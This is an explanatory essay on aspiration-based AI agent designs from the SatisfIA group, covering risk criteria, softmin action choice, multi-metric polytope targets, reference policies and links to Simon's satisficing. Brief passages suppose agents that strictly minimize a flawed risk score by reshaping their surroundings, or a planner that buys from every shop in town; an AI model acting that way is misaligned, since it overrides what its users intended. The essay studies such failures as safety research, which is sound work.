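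and the expected scores of later steps come on top. The agent needs an estimate because it hasn't settled its own probabilities yet. With one metric, the suggested value is 1/3. If a household walks to the market on 60% of days, stays at home on 30% and takes public transport on 10%, the scores for this step are −0.59, 0.11 and 1.20. An action that nobody has ever taken scores infinity. As with the quantilizer's base distribution, the criterion is only as good as the record, and there is no record for tasks that people have never done.

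These criteria require more computation than the one-step scores. To calculate the variance or the divergence, the agent has to know all the probabilities of its later choices, whereas the basic procedure only draws one action at a time. To use the entropy-based criteria, a learning agent would also have to learn the transition probabilities. Dima and colleagues also mention a different kind of criterion for agents with an imperfect model, which favours actions the agent can learn from. It may conflict with the others, since the agent often learns the most from unfamiliar actions.

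Looking ahead doesn't by itself solve the fourteen-apple task, on which the one-step scores failed. Suppose the model records only the day and the number of apples. Every plan that meets the target then ends with fourteen apples, so these plans all have zero variance and the same final state. Their disordering potential is also the same, because the agent has 13 possible actions on each remaining day whatever it harvests today. Of the four criteria, only divergence from a default policy could favour two apples a day, and only if people usually harvest that way.

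### Why the agent doesn't minimize risk

The group advises against always taking the action with the lowest risk score, and against minimizing any of its other criteria. For the performance score, one reason is that only a few actions may minimize it, especially towards the end of a task, which would leave no room for safety. The other is that many team members believe some randomness makes an agent safer. Dima and colleagues make a similar point about quantilizers, arguing that an action chosen at random from the adequate ones is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

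The agent therefore draws its candidate actions with a softmin choice:

probability of action a ∝ exp(−β × risk score of a)

The larger β is, the more the agent favours actions with low scores. At β = 0 it ignores the scores, and as β grows without limit, it approaches always choosing the action with the lowest score. If nobody knows a sensible value for β, the group suggests setting β = η / (highest score − lowest score). The least risky action is then always exp(η) times as likely as the riskiest one.

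The effect is weaker than it looks, because the agent still has to meet its target. In the errand example with a target of 2.5, the disordering potential as the risk score and a ratio of 10 to 1, the weights are 1 for staying at home, 0.23 for walking and 0.1 for public transport. The under-achieving candidate can be staying at home or public transport, and the agent draws staying at home in 91% of cases. The over-achieving candidate can be walking or public transport, and the agent draws walking in 70% of cases. Whenever public transport is one of the two candidates, the agent takes it, since it meets the target exactly and doesn't need another action to balance it. The agent ends up walking in 53% of cases, taking public transport, the riskiest action, in 36% and staying at home in 11%. With a ratio of 1,000 to 1, the share for public transport falls to about 7%.

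Random choice also becomes riskier over long periods. If a harmful action has a probability of 0.1% at every step, an agent that acts for 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of taking it at least once. With an upper limit on the odds ratio, the agent never fully excludes a bad action, however high its score.

Filters can exclude actions outright. The agent could first discard every action that scores outside the lowest tenth of the range on one risk score, then filter the rest with a second score, and use the last score for the softmin choice. But filters can conflict with the target. In the errand, filtering this way by disordering potential would leave only staying at home, so the agent would bring home nothing. To avoid this, designers would have to filter the under-achieving and over-achieving actions separately.

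A different method is to combine several scores into one. Dima and colleagues use a weighted sum in the softmin formula. A sum allows unlimited trade-offs, so a very good score on one criterion can make up for a terrible one on another. To limit this, the group borrows a formula from the economics of production:

L = 1 − (Σ bᵢ × (1 − Lᵢ)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here the Lᵢ are the single scores, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the weights bᵢ add up to 1. The parameter ρ sets how far one score can make up for another. Take one action with scores of 0 and 0.9, another with two scores of 0.5, and equal weights:

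| ρ | Scores 0 and 0.9 | Scores 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weighted average) | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| towards −∞ (worst score counts) | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The lopsided action looks safer with the weighted average but much riskier with the other two settings. The group doesn't propose values for ρ or the weights, so someone still has to choose them.

### Whether a risk score is a new proxy

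A combined risk score is a measurable stand-in for safety, just as clicks are a stand-in for the value of a news feed. The group recognizes this, and expects that designers will be tempted to combine every plausible criterion into one safety function but may still forget something. An agent that strictly minimized that function would be another optimizer with a misspecified objective.

People are unpredictable, so a house full of them has more disordering potential than an empty one. An agent that pushed this score as low as possible would prefer surroundings where little can happen, and might work to bring them about. Strict minimization would also break the central rule of *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, which forbids it for functions of the state or course of the world, including disordering potential and the distance from the initial state.

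The group proposes keeping enough randomness in the final choice, whatever the score. This reduces the damage a flawed score can do, but it also reduces the benefit of a good one, as in the errand example. How much randomness is enough depends on how far one trusts the score, and the group has no method for measuring that. Because the proposal keeps the target separate from the risk score, an error in the score can lead the agent to a worse way of meeting its target but can't stop it from meeting the target on average.

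### No published tests of the criteria

The group planned to test such ideas in simulations. *SatisfIA*, its call for volunteers, announced experiments in the AI safety gridworlds, small simulated worlds built to reveal particular kinds of unsafe behaviour. The group would also try to prove or disprove hypotheses about safety. SatisfIA's website lists simulations of this kind as part of the work but gives no results. The group also promised further posts on simple test environments and better safety criteria, but the list of posts in Heitzig's collection includes no post on either.

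Dima and colleagues' numerical experiments concern a different part of their algorithm, the search for reference policies, and their supplementary video only shows how targets change during one sample task. A search found only one published trial of any of the criteria, the fourteen-apple week, which the group worked out by hand for the one-step scores. Nobody appears to have compared an agent that uses disordering potential, or any other criterion that looks ahead, with a maximizer or with an agent that picks suitable actions at random.

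## Meeting several criteria at once: the paper of August 2024

The SatisfIA website suggests telling a climate-managing AI system to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without decreasing global GDP. This task has two evaluation metrics, but the group's algorithm as of April 2024 could handle only one. In August, Dima and colleagues published a version for any number of metrics. They presented the paper that October at a conference on algorithmic decision theory in New Brunswick and corrected it in February 2025.

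As with the fruit basket, the Total is now a vector, a list with one number for each metric. A trip that brings home six items for three euros has the Total (6, 3).

The target is a convex polytope, a convex region with flat sides and a finite number of corners, such as a triangle or a box. Simon's separate thresholds for salary and climate also define a region, but a polytope can make the limit on one metric depend on another, as in the fruit basket with its price limit per item. The region must also be bounded, so the designers would have to add an upper limit for GDP, which the climate task lacks. This limit can be higher than any GDP the agent could achieve. The agent would then be a satisficer for GDP but not for temperature.

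Dima and colleagues place this kind of goal between two others. Quantilizers and Decision Transformers work with a single number, which is too restrictive for many tasks. Active inference agents, a design from neuroscience, try to bring about a particular probability distribution of observations, which allows a range of goals so wide that it is hard to study formally.

### Which averages an agent can achieve

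As in the apple errand, the agent needs to know which expected Totals it can still achieve. These form the feasibility set, which it could compute backwards from the end of the task, where the only possible Total is zero for every metric. The feasibility set of an action is the average of the feasibility sets of the possible next states, weighted by probability, with each set shifted by the change in the metrics during that transition. The feasibility set of a state contains every mixture of points from the feasibility sets of its available actions.

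With one metric, every feasibility set is an interval, and the agent only has to store its two ends. With two metrics, each set is a polygon, and the number of corners can grow at every step. If an action leads with equal probability to two states whose feasibility sets are triangles, the average of the two triangles can have six corners. With more metrics, the shapes get complicated even faster.

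Dima and colleagues prove that the corners always belong to simple policies, which use neither randomness nor memory. The proof has three steps:

1. For every policy with a memory, there is one without a memory that visits each state and takes each action there equally often on average. Both have the same expected Total.
2. The feasibility set is convex, so its corners determine it completely. Each corner is the farthest point of the set in some direction, so its policy maximizes some weighted sum of the metrics.
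3. For any weighted sum, at least one of the best policies involves no randomness.

There are usually far too many such policies to check all of them. Most of their expected Totals lie inside the set rather than at its corners, but the agent can't tell which ones without a lot of computation.

### A few reference policies instead of the whole set

Dima and colleagues avoid this computation by using only part of the feasibility set. For d metrics, the agent chooses d + 1 reference policies in advance. Their expected Totals are the corners of a simplex, which is a line segment for one metric, a triangle for two and a tetrahedron for three. The simplex lies inside the feasibility set because that set is convex. The agent calculates a simplex for every state and every action, always with the same reference policies. With two metrics, it stores three points, or six numbers, for each simplex.

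The number d + 1 comes from geometry. Any point in a polygon lies in some triangle formed by three of the polygon's corners, and in d dimensions, any point in a polytope lies in some simplex formed by d + 1 of its corners. So whenever the target region contains a feasible point, there are d + 1 deterministic policies whose simplex contains that point.

The simplices can replace the feasibility sets for two reasons. In any state, each reference policy takes one particular action, so its corner of the state's simplex is also a corner of that action's simplex. And after any action, each corner is the average of the corresponding corners in the next states, plus the change in the criteria during that step. The agent can therefore always pass its target on without leaving the simplices. But it treats everything outside them as impossible, so it may miss a better way of doing the task.

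### One decision, worked through

An invented shopping trip illustrates how the agent decides. The agent goes out only once and has four options. The two metrics are items bought and euros spent, and the target is four items for four euros.

```
euros
  9 |                  S
  8 |
  7 |
  6 |                        S  supermarket  (6, 9)
  5 |                        M  market       (6, 3)
  4 |            *           C  corner shop  (3, 3)
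  3 |         C        M     H  stay home    (0, 0)
  2 |                        *  target       (4, 4)
  1 |
  0 |H
    +-------------------
     0  1  2  3  4  5  6   items
```

The reference policies are staying at home, the market and the supermarket. The target is exactly in the middle of their triangle, so the agent can meet it by choosing each of them with probability 1/3. But this plan never uses the corner shop, although that is the option closest to the target. The algorithm gives the agent a way to include it:

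1. **Directions.** The agent draws a line from the centre of the target to each corner of the triangle. For each line, it lists the actions whose own simplices touch that line. Because the trip ends after one action, each action's simplex is just a point. The line towards home touches the corner shop and staying at home. Each of the other two lines touches only the shop at its end.
2. **Candidates.** The agent picks one action from each list. It also picks one action freely from all that are available. In these choices it can apply the safety criteria, such as disordering potential.
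3. **Targets for the candidates.** For each candidate, the agent shifts a copy of the target region towards the candidate's simplex and shrinks the copy if necessary, until it fits. In the shopping trip, every copy shrinks to a point.
4. **Mixture.** The agent calculates how likely each candidate should be. The mixture of their targets must lie in the original region, and the free choice should be as likely as possible.
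5. **Action.** The agent draws one candidate with these probabilities, carries it out and remembers its target.

Suppose the free choice is the corner shop and the other candidates are staying at home, the market and the supermarket. With the probabilities c, h, m and s, step 4 becomes a linear program, which means finding the largest value of a simple sum under limits that are also simple sums:

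make c as large as possible, where

3c + 6m + 6s = 4 (items),

3c + 3m + 9s = 4 (euros),

c + h + m + s = 1, and no probability is negative.

The equations for the items and for the sum of the probabilities give h = 1/3 − c/2, so c can't exceed 2/3. When c is 2/3, h is 0, and the equation for euros makes m and s 1/6 each.

| Plan | Stay home | Market | Supermarket | Corner shop | Variance of the Total |
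|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policies only | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 22 |
| Corner shop as the free choice | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 7 |

Both plans average four items for four euros, but no single trip yields that result. With the corner shop, results are typically closer to the target, and the agent spends nine euros only half as often.

The mixture in step 4 always exists. In the example, the shifts from the target to the three reference policies are (−4, −4), (2, −1) and (2, 5). They add up to zero, so equal probabilities bring the average back to the target. If the corner shop replaces staying at home, its shift is only (−1, −1), a quarter as long, so it needs four times the weight of the others. The probabilities are then 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The general proof works the same way. Whatever candidates the agent picks, each shift points from the target's centre towards a corner of the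 simplex, and suitable weights make the shifts cancel.

A larger target region gives the agent more freedom. If the household accepts an average of 3.5 to 4.5 for both items and euros, the agent can choose the corner shop with probability 5/6, and the market and the supermarket with probability 1/12 each. The expected Total is then (3.5, 3.5), at the edge of the region.

The shape of the region also matters. If the average must be exactly four euros, the agent has to visit the supermarket at least one time in six, because nothing else costs more than three euros. If the request were for four items on average for at most four euros, the agent could go to the corner shop two times out of three and otherwise to the market, spending three euros on every trip.

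The basic algorithm allowed any suitable pair of actions, including the two extremes of the climate lottery. The new algorithm reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the free choice is a moderate action that can meet the target alone, the agent takes it with probability 1. If the free choice would cause an ice age, the agent makes it as likely as it can and balances it with an action that would make the climate hot. The agent's safety therefore still depends on how it picks the candidate actions.

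### Passing a region on to the next state

In longer tasks, the agent has to turn its target for an action into a target for the state it reaches. With one metric, it keeps the target's relative position in the achievable range. With several metrics, it expresses a point as a weighted average of the simplex's corners and keeps the weights.

Suppose the household sends the agent to a town where the shops are equally likely to be full or to have only a third of everything. The reference policies there are to buy nothing, to go to the market or to go to the supermarket. Before the agent knows how full the shops are, the corners are averages of those in the two cases:

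| | Buy nothing | Market | Supermarket | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shops | (0, 0) | (6, 3) | (6, 9) | (4.5, 4.5) |
| Nearly empty shops | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Average | (0, 0) | (4, 2) | (4, 6) | (3, 3) |

A target of (3, 3) for the trip corresponds to weights of 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8. The same weights give (4.5, 4.5) if the shops are full and (1.5, 1.5) if they are nearly empty, which average to (3, 3).

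This method fails if the agent applies it to every point of a region. Suppose the target region for an action is the diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and there are two equally likely next states. In one, the simplex is stretched by half in the direction of items and squeezed by half in the direction of euros, and in the other the reverse happens. The new targets would be a line from (0, 0) to (1.5, 0.5) and a line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1.5). An agent that achieved (1.5, 0.5) in the first state and (0, 0) in the second would meet both targets, but its average would be (0.75, 0.25), which isn't on the original diagonal. *Aspiration-based designs Outlook* (Heitzig, Joss Oliver and colleagues, April 2024) still rescaled the whole region in this way, so its sketch had no guarantee for regions with more than one metric.

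The August paper rescales only the centre of the region and puts an undistorted copy of the region around the new centre. Averaging identical copies of a convex region gives the same region, so the average stays inside the original region. If a copy sticks out of the next state's simplex, the agent shrinks it until it fits, which can only make the average more precise. The agent does this shrinking only for the state it reaches.

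The paper's supplement describes another option, cutting off the part that sticks out. This leaves the agent a larger region, but each cut can add as many as d + 1 new sides, and the number of corners may become very large. Dima and colleagues expect this variant to be slower, though they haven't analysed it formally.

The agent may also shrink the region on purpose, because smaller targets for the candidates leave more room in step 4 and make the free choice more likely. But a region that shrinks too early restricts what the agent can do later. The paper suggests a schedule in which the agent multiplies the width of the region at each step by at most

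(1 − 1/T)^(1/d),

where T is the number of steps left. With two metrics and ten steps, the agent first takes 5% off the width and the height, and so a tenth off the area. The area then falls evenly until the region is a single point at the end. In a sample run on a 5-by-5 grid, this final point still lay inside the original region.

The guarantee and its assumptions are the same as for one metric, except that the target region must overlap the simplex of the initial state. In the proof, step 4 keeps the average inside the region when the agent chooses an action, and the undistorted copies keep it there when the agent moves to the next state.

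The move to the next state also requires the assumption that no simplex is flat. If all three reference policies led to the same result after some action, the triangle would collapse to a point, as every triangle does in the one-step shopping trip, and a point in it would no longer have unique weights. Dima and colleagues argue that this almost never happens if there are enough actions with enough possible consequences.

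### Finding the reference policies

The agent first looks for one feasible point x in the target region. It then searches for d + 1 policies whose expected Totals surround x. To find the first, it picks a random direction and works backwards through the task, choosing in each state the action whose expected Total lies most nearly in that direction from x. For each later policy, it repeats this with the average of the directions from the earlier policies' expected Totals to x. After each new policy, the agent uses a linear program to check whether the expected Totals found so far surround x.

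In the shopping trip, x is (4, 4). If the first direction is "more items", the market at (6, 3) fits best. The next direction points away from the market, towards fewer items and more euros. Staying at home and the corner shop fit equally well, because they lie on the same line from the target. If the agent picks staying at home, the average direction is almost exactly "more euros", which leads to the supermarket. The market, staying at home and the supermarket surround the target, so the search ends.

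The search uses angles, so it depends on the units of measurement. If the agent counted cents instead of euros, the search would find the option of going to the supermarket before the option of staying at home. Such changes don't affect the rest of the algorithm, except for some safety criteria, such as the variance.

Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how long the search takes, but they estimate it and report an experiment. If the policies' expected Totals lay in random directions from the target x, the agent would need 2d + 1 attempts on average, where d is the number of metrics. With two metrics, the average would be five attempts. The first three points would surround the target with probability 1/4, and the first four with probability 1/2.

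The experiment used randomly generated tasks with ten steps. Each state had two actions with two possible results each, which makes over a million possible endings, and every step changed each metric by a random amount between 0 and 1. The target was 5 for every metric. In 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics d from one to eight, the average number of attempts was always below 2d + 1. The paper therefore conjectures that the number of attempts also grows in proportion to d in other well-behaved random tasks.

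The paper regards having only two actions as a kind of worst case, because the agent often can't move in the direction it wants. But the target was easy. Ten changes averaging 0.5 add up to 5, so the target was in the middle of what random behaviour achieves, with policies on all sides of it. Near the edge of the feasibility set, nearly all policies lie on the same side of the target, and the search could take much longer.

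### How much computing the agent needs

| Part of the algorithm | Computing time | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating one reference policy | proportional to the number of possible transitions | follows from working backwards once |
| Number of attempts to find all reference policies | proportional to d | conjecture |
| Choosing an action | at most proportional to d⁴ × number of actions | proved if the target is a simplex |
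| Passing the target on to the next state | at most proportional to d³ | proved if the target is a simplex |

The last two rows also contain a factor for the precision of the calculation. Neither row depends on the number of states, so once the agent has its reference policies, it can decide quickly even in a large model. Calculating the reference policies is harder, because every attempt has to go through all the transitions, and their number grows exponentially with the length of a task like the random ones above.

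The paper describes the algorithm as polynomial in the number of metrics. This is true when the target region is a simplex, but the general bounds depend on how many corners the region has. With ten metrics, a simplex has 11 corners, and a box, which sets a separate range for each metric, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Separate ranges are probably what users would most naturally ask for, and the proved bound for them grows exponentially with the number of metrics. A user could ask for a simplex inside the box instead, but would lose part of the acceptable region.

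Steps 1 to 5 draw only a few candidates, too few for safety criteria that look ahead. With ten actions and three metrics, there are up to 100,000 combinations of candidates, each with its own linear program. The supplement therefore gives a variant that averages the targets of all possible candidates in each direction and solves a single linear program.

### Limits on the probability of events

The 95% threshold for the tea was a target probability for a single event. With several metrics of this kind, a user can ask for a probability of at least α for each desirable event and at most β for each undesirable one. The events don't have to be independent, and more than one can happen.

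Suppose a butler should serve tea with a probability of at least 95% and break something with a probability of at most 1%. If it works quickly, it succeeds 99% of the time but breaks something 3% of the time. If it works slowly, it succeeds 93% of the time and never breaks anything. Neither way meets both requirements. If the butler works quickly one time in three and slowly otherwise, it succeeds exactly 95% of the time and breaks something exactly 1% of the time.

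The household might not think this is what it asked for, since the risk on the quick days is three times the limit. The risk is within the limit only when calculated before the butler draws its lot. The same would be true of an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe, where there may be no later draws to offset a bad one. Dima and colleagues still see this kind of target as potentially useful for provably safe AI, because a user can state it precisely and the algorithm can guarantee it for a given model.

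### A satisficer that becomes stricter

With the interval algorithm of spring 2024, an agent told to get "at least 3 apples" would still have a target that reaches up to 6 when it arrives at the market. With the August algorithm, the target may no longer reach that high by then.

With the suggested schedule, the agent halves the width of the interval on the first step, from 3 to 1.5. If it takes public transport, which has the range 2 to 4, its target for that action becomes 2.5 to 4. At the market, the range is 3 to 6. The agent rescales the centre of its target from 3.25 to 4.875 but keeps the width, so the new target is 4.125 to 5.625. It may then buy two packs with probability at most 7/8, whereas a satisficer could buy two every time.

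Dima and colleagues conclude that even an agent that starts as a satisficer can come to avoid maximizing in more situations than a satisficer would. This is a by-product of how the agent passes on its target, not a limit the user set. If the agent rescaled the ends of the interval as well as the centre, it would behave like a quantilizer, but this is possible only with a single metric.

### Learning to reach a convex target

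Convex targets for several expected values are older than the SatisfIA project. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019), Altman showed in 1999 how to use a linear program to find a policy that maximizes a reward under linear limits on expected values, if the agent knows its environment. The paper's own algorithm, APPROPO, learns by trial and error in an unknown environment and accepts any convex target region.

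APPROPO treats the task as a game between two players. One player chooses a weight for each metric to penalize how the agent currently misses the target. The other player finds a policy that does as well as possible under these weights, and can use any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to do so. After many rounds, the agent keeps all the policies found. At the start of each task, it draws one at random and follows it to the end.

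The shopping trip is a simplified example. Suppose the first two policies are the market and the supermarket, which together average six items and six euros. Both numbers are too high, so the next round penalizes items and euros equally. The best response is to stay at home, which brings the average of the three policies down to four items and four euros.

Miryoosefi and colleagues prove that the distance between the average and the target falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, apart from an error that remains if the learning algorithm is imperfect. Halving the distance therefore takes four times as many rounds.

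They tested APPROPO in a small grid world in which a Mars rover has to reach a goal without hitting rocks. The probability of hitting a rock had to be at most 0.2 and the reward at least −0.17. Over 25 runs, APPROPO met these limits and earned about as much reward as an earlier method for constrained tasks, with a similar amount of training. It could also keep the rover's visits close to an even spread over part of the grid, a constraint the earlier method can't handle.

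The target looks the same as an aspiration but has a different purpose. Miryoosefi and colleagues wanted to restrict agents that otherwise pursue a reward, and they describe how to use APPROPO to find the highest reward within the limits. Each of its policies maximizes some weighted sum of the metrics, so in the shopping trip it would choose at random among the extremes and never visit the corner shop, which lies inside the triangle. A less strict version of APPROPO accepts any policy whose reward reaches a threshold, so it could visit the corner shop.

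Dima and colleagues also need policies that maximize something, but only as reference points, and their agent can take intermediate actions. They also note that their agent calculates its policy from a known model and meets the target exactly after a fixed amount of computation, while APPROPO only approaches it. If the conjecture about the search for reference policies is right, they add, their method might also learn faster in an unknown environment. It would need a number of learning runs proportional to the number of metrics, whereas APPROPO appears to need up to 1/ε² runs for an error of ε.

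That comparison favours the new method more than the evidence allows. Each learning run would only estimate the simplices, and Dumas's 2023 experiments had shown that rescaling works badly when the estimates are wrong. Dima and colleagues mention encouraging preliminary results with learning agents, but only for a single metric. If an agent does know its environment, a linear program like Altman's can also find a policy that meets a polytope target. The new algorithm adds a choice between actions at every step, which safety criteria can guide.

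Researchers have also continued to combine convex limits with optimization in planning. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) presents a method for finding the policy with the lowest cost among those that meet the limits. In one of its examples, the agent must stay close to recorded behaviour. Such a limit may also help when a model is reliable only near a familiar policy. SatisfIA's criterion of divergence from a default policy has a similar effect, but it makes unusual actions less likely without ruling them out.

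### The outlook of April 2024 and later work

The outlook post by Heitzig and colleagues previewed longer posts about complex environments. In it, they gave the first sketch of the algorithm for several metrics and proposed that agents plan on several levels. A higher level would divide a complex task into subtasks, and a lower level would carry them out. For example, an agent organizing a dinner could give its shopping routine the target of buying ten pieces of fruit for at most ten euros.

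Dima and colleagues returned to this idea in August and noted that aspirations can arise this way even if the overall goal is to maximize something. The shopping routine would then have a modest target, but the planner above it might not. If the dinner planner's goal were to impress the guests as much as possible, it could order fruit from every shop in town, with a reasonable target for each purchase. A guarantee for every subtask therefore doesn't extend to the whole task.

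The longer posts had not appeared by November 2025, when Heitzig's collection still listed the teaser. The SatisfIA website also mentions agents that can't observe the full state of their environment, which the August paper doesn't cover. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) studies which average pay-offs agents can achieve on several objectives in such environments, and how far mixtures of a limited number of strategies can reproduce what a randomizing agent achieves. Such results could help extend the idea of reference policies, but they don't provide a rule for updating a target.

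A search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that extends the algorithm of Dima and colleagues or tests it in realistic environments. Heitzig turned to a different question in a 2025 preprint with Ram Potham about agents that softly maximize a measure of human power (CV in Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, *Dr. Jobst Heitzig*, 2025).

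## How much of Simon's idea survives in the new designs

Lewin's ring throwers, Simon's house seller and the SatisfIA agents all have "aspirations", but the older theories describe how people choose, while the designs of the 2020s specify how to build a machine. Some parts of the older idea survive almost unchanged in the new designs, and others are reversed.

| | Older theories | Designs of 2023 and 2024 | What survives |
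|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the level | the person choosing | a user | little |
| Why it moves | success and failure | to keep the original target on average | only a surface likeness |
| Shape | a minimum | a value, range or region with an upper end | the minimum, as a special case |
| What it applies to | single results | the average result | Simon's rule, as a special case |
| Several goals | no common scale | no common scale | nearly everything |
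| Reason not to maximize | people can't | machines might | nothing |
| The optimum | the chooser never finds it | the agent calculates it and avoids it | nothing |

### Who sets the level, and why it moves

The new agents get their targets from a user, whereas the people in the earlier work set their own. Lewin's subjects announced their goals, and the seller in the house example decides which price is acceptable. Participants in Selten's experiments also chose which variables to set goals for, and could replace them at any time. The glossary in SatisfIA's introductory post defines an agent as a machine with sensors, actuators and a decision algorithm, and the group does not assume that it has a goal of its own. Dima and colleagues compare the target to an instruction.

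This makes mistakes harder to notice. A seller who asks too much sees the offers fall short and can lower the price, but an agent with a badly chosen target meets it, and the user has to notice that the target was wrong.

Selten's monopoly game suggests how much the choice of goals can matter. Participants had to manage profit, quality and brand awareness, because neglecting quality or advertising raised profit at first but lowered it later. Those whose goals covered all three in more of the periods tended to earn more. The most successful participant had such goals in every period and earned over 94% of the highest possible profit, while the least successful had them in few periods, if any. The goals may not have caused the difference, since the better players may have been better at everything. But SatisfIA users also choose what their goals cover when they pick the evaluation metrics.

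In the older theories, the aspiration level generally rises after success and falls after failure. The new agent's target can follow the same pattern, but it does so because what the agent can still achieve has changed. In the apple errand with a target of 2.5, the target rises to 3.75 if public transport arrives in time and falls to 0 if it doesn't.

An invented example shows how the two explanations differ. Suppose a merchant gives the agent either four apples or none, with equal probability, and the agent can then collect up to 10 more. Before the visit, the agent can achieve an average total of 2 to 12 apples. A target of 7 is halfway up this range, so whatever the merchant gives it, the agent then aims for five more. It ends with nine or five, which average 7. One of Lewin's subjects would probably have aimed higher after the gift.

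The two approaches also differ when the target is out of reach. If a user asks for an average of eight apples and the agent can get at most six, the basic algorithm has no over-achieving action to pick, and the user has to set a new target. Simon's chooser would instead lower the target until some alternative became satisfactory.

One equation in the game-theory models looks just like the SatisfIA guarantee. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray required a player's aspiration level to equal their long-run average pay-off. But in their 2001 model, players move the level towards the pay-offs they get, whereas the SatisfIA agent changes its behaviour so that the average matches the level.

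### Minimums, ceilings and averages

Simon's pay-off thresholds are all minimums, and his upper limits apply only to resources. In his 1955 paper, he compared satisficing to testing whether a plan is feasible, a routine step in linear programming. A mobilization plan, for example, must not require more workers or steelworks than the country has. If the planner also wants the pay-off to exceed some amount, the plan must satisfy one more inequality, but the planner doesn't have to check whether another plan would do better.

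Dima and colleagues also express an aspiration as a set of linear constraints, but they don't separate resources from pay-offs. In their fruit basket example, the constraints limit the euros spent, as Simon's planner might, but they also cap the amount of fruit, which his planner would have had no reason to limit. This ceiling on the desired thing is the main addition of the new designs. An agent without it is a satisficer and has no limit on how much it may collect.

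Simon's rule also requires every possible result to be satisfactory, whereas the new agents only have to meet their target on average. A user could still reproduce his rule by setting a target for the probability of a satisfactory result. For example, the metric could be 1 if the agent brings home at least three apples and 0 otherwise, with a target of exactly 1. Public transport then succeeds with a probability of at most 2/3, so the agent always walks. At the market it may buy one pack or two, as Simon's rule allows.

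But 1 is also the highest value this metric can have, so the agent has to make success as probable as possible. If no action were certain to succeed, the agent could not meet the target. Dima and colleagues avoid this by setting the required probability below 1. However, their agent needs the probabilities of all results, which Simon's chooser does not.

### Goals without a common scale

In 1955, Simon complained that "the classical theory does not tolerate the incomparability of oranges and apples." Dima and colleagues also used a basket of oranges and apples as their example in 2024, though nothing shows that they had his sentence in mind. Their agent never combines the metrics of its task into one value, so this part of Simon's idea survives almost unchanged.

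The new targets allow some exchange between goals, unlike Simon's separate minimums and Selten's goal variables. In the fruit basket example, an orange can replace an apple because only their sum is fixed.

Another difference is that the SatisfIA agent keeps its task metrics separate but can combine its risk scores in a weighted sum, which reintroduces a common scale for safety. *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (Selten, 1996) handles uncertainty by treating risk as one more goal variable with its own aspiration level. In Selten's financial game, participants could set the default rate that the institution had to survive. The design in the 2024 paper can treat the probability of an event this way, but its other risk measures remain scores.

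### Calculating the optimum in order to avoid it

The new designs differ most from Simon's idea in what the chooser calculates. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), described two ways to make decisions with limited computing power. One is to simplify the problem until its optimum is easy enough to calculate. The other is to keep a more realistic model of the world and look for a good enough decision, instead of the best one, using a reasonable amount of computation.

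The SatisfIA agent takes the first approach, solving a small model of the task, but doesn't use the solution as its plan. It calculates the highest and lowest expected Totals in the model, which takes the same work as finding the maximizing and minimizing policies, and then looks for actions in between. This takes more computation than maximizing alone.

The agent does far more computation than Simon's chess player, who examined fewer than 100 lines of play. The random tasks in the experiment by Dima and colleagues had only ten steps, but each contained 4 + 16 + … + 4¹⁰, or about 1.4 million, transitions. The agent goes through all of them for each reference policy it tries.

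In the new designs, the agent calculates the optimum, which only the researcher knew in the older work. Simon's appendix derives the best price for the house, but his real sellers never calculate it. Selten's team found the highest possible profit in the monopoly game using dynamic programming, the same kind of backward calculation that the SatisfIA agent performs. They graded participants against this figure, which the participants had no way of finding themselves.

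By SatisfIA's definition, this doesn't make the agent a maximizer, because the agent uses the highest value only to mark the top of a range and doesn't output the action that achieves it. The exception is when its target has reached the top of the range, so only the maximum is left.

The definition is reasonable, but in another sense the agent is very close to a maximizer. It already has every number a maximizer needs, so a programmer could turn it into one by replacing the choice between two actions with "take the action with the highest value". Simon's seller could not become a maximizer so easily, because he would first need to know the distribution of all future offers.

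The proof by Dima and colleagues works for any memoryless reference policies, as long as the target overlaps the region they span, so the guarantee doesn't require the optimum. For a target of 2.5 apples, "stay at home" and "walk and buy one pack" are enough, since their expected Totals are 0 and 3. The agent could then meet the target without working out which plan brings home the most, but it could no longer accept a target above 3. Dumas had done something similar in 2023, taking the ends of the range from two learning agents with fixed relative aspirations.

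Such an agent would have less information about extreme plans, as Simon's chooser does, but it would save little computation. It still has to evaluate the reference policies in every state it might reach, and once it has the value of each action, finding the highest takes almost no extra time. With several metrics, the search for reference policies still optimizes for a direction, such as "more items and fewer euros", instead of maximizing the amount of any one metric.

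### Motive and documented influence

Simon rejected maximization because decision-makers can't find the best option, whereas the SatisfIA group rejects it because its agent can find that option and the group fears what would happen if the agent acted on it. The group also wants its algorithms to stay practical in large environments, so computing time limits how it builds the agent, but that isn't why the agent has aspirations.

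Simon's motive appears in the project's glossary, which defines satisficing as choosing an option that meets a predefined level of acceptability instead of searching, perhaps exhaustively, for the best one. The entry stresses practicality and efficiency and doesn't mention danger. The introductory post groups satisficing with quantilizers and describes the project as related but "largely complementary" to such ideas.

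Simon's documented influence on these designs is mainly the concept of satisficing. In 2023, *Aspiration-Based Q-Learning* named it as an inspiration, and Dumas put the word in the title of his internship report. A 2024 paper by Dima and colleagues lists satisficing as a keyword and includes it as a special case of its algorithm. The paper cites Simon once, for the word "satisficer". The cited article, from 1956, is the sequel to his paper with the house seller. In the sequel, Simon shifted his focus from the person choosing to the environment.

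None of the paper's 18 references is to Selten, Lewin or the game-theory literature on aspirations. Most concern AI, planning and the mathematics the algorithm needs.

The group knew that others had used aspiration levels that change with experience. Its glossary describes learning methods that adjust the level after feedback to collect more reward in the long run, and the group adds that its own project assumes no such underlying utility function. The entry names no authors, and its description doesn't fit the theories of Selten or the game theorists. Selten presented his theory as a model of behaviour that does not optimize, and the players in the models that Ray and colleagues survey only compare past pay-offs with their aspiration level.

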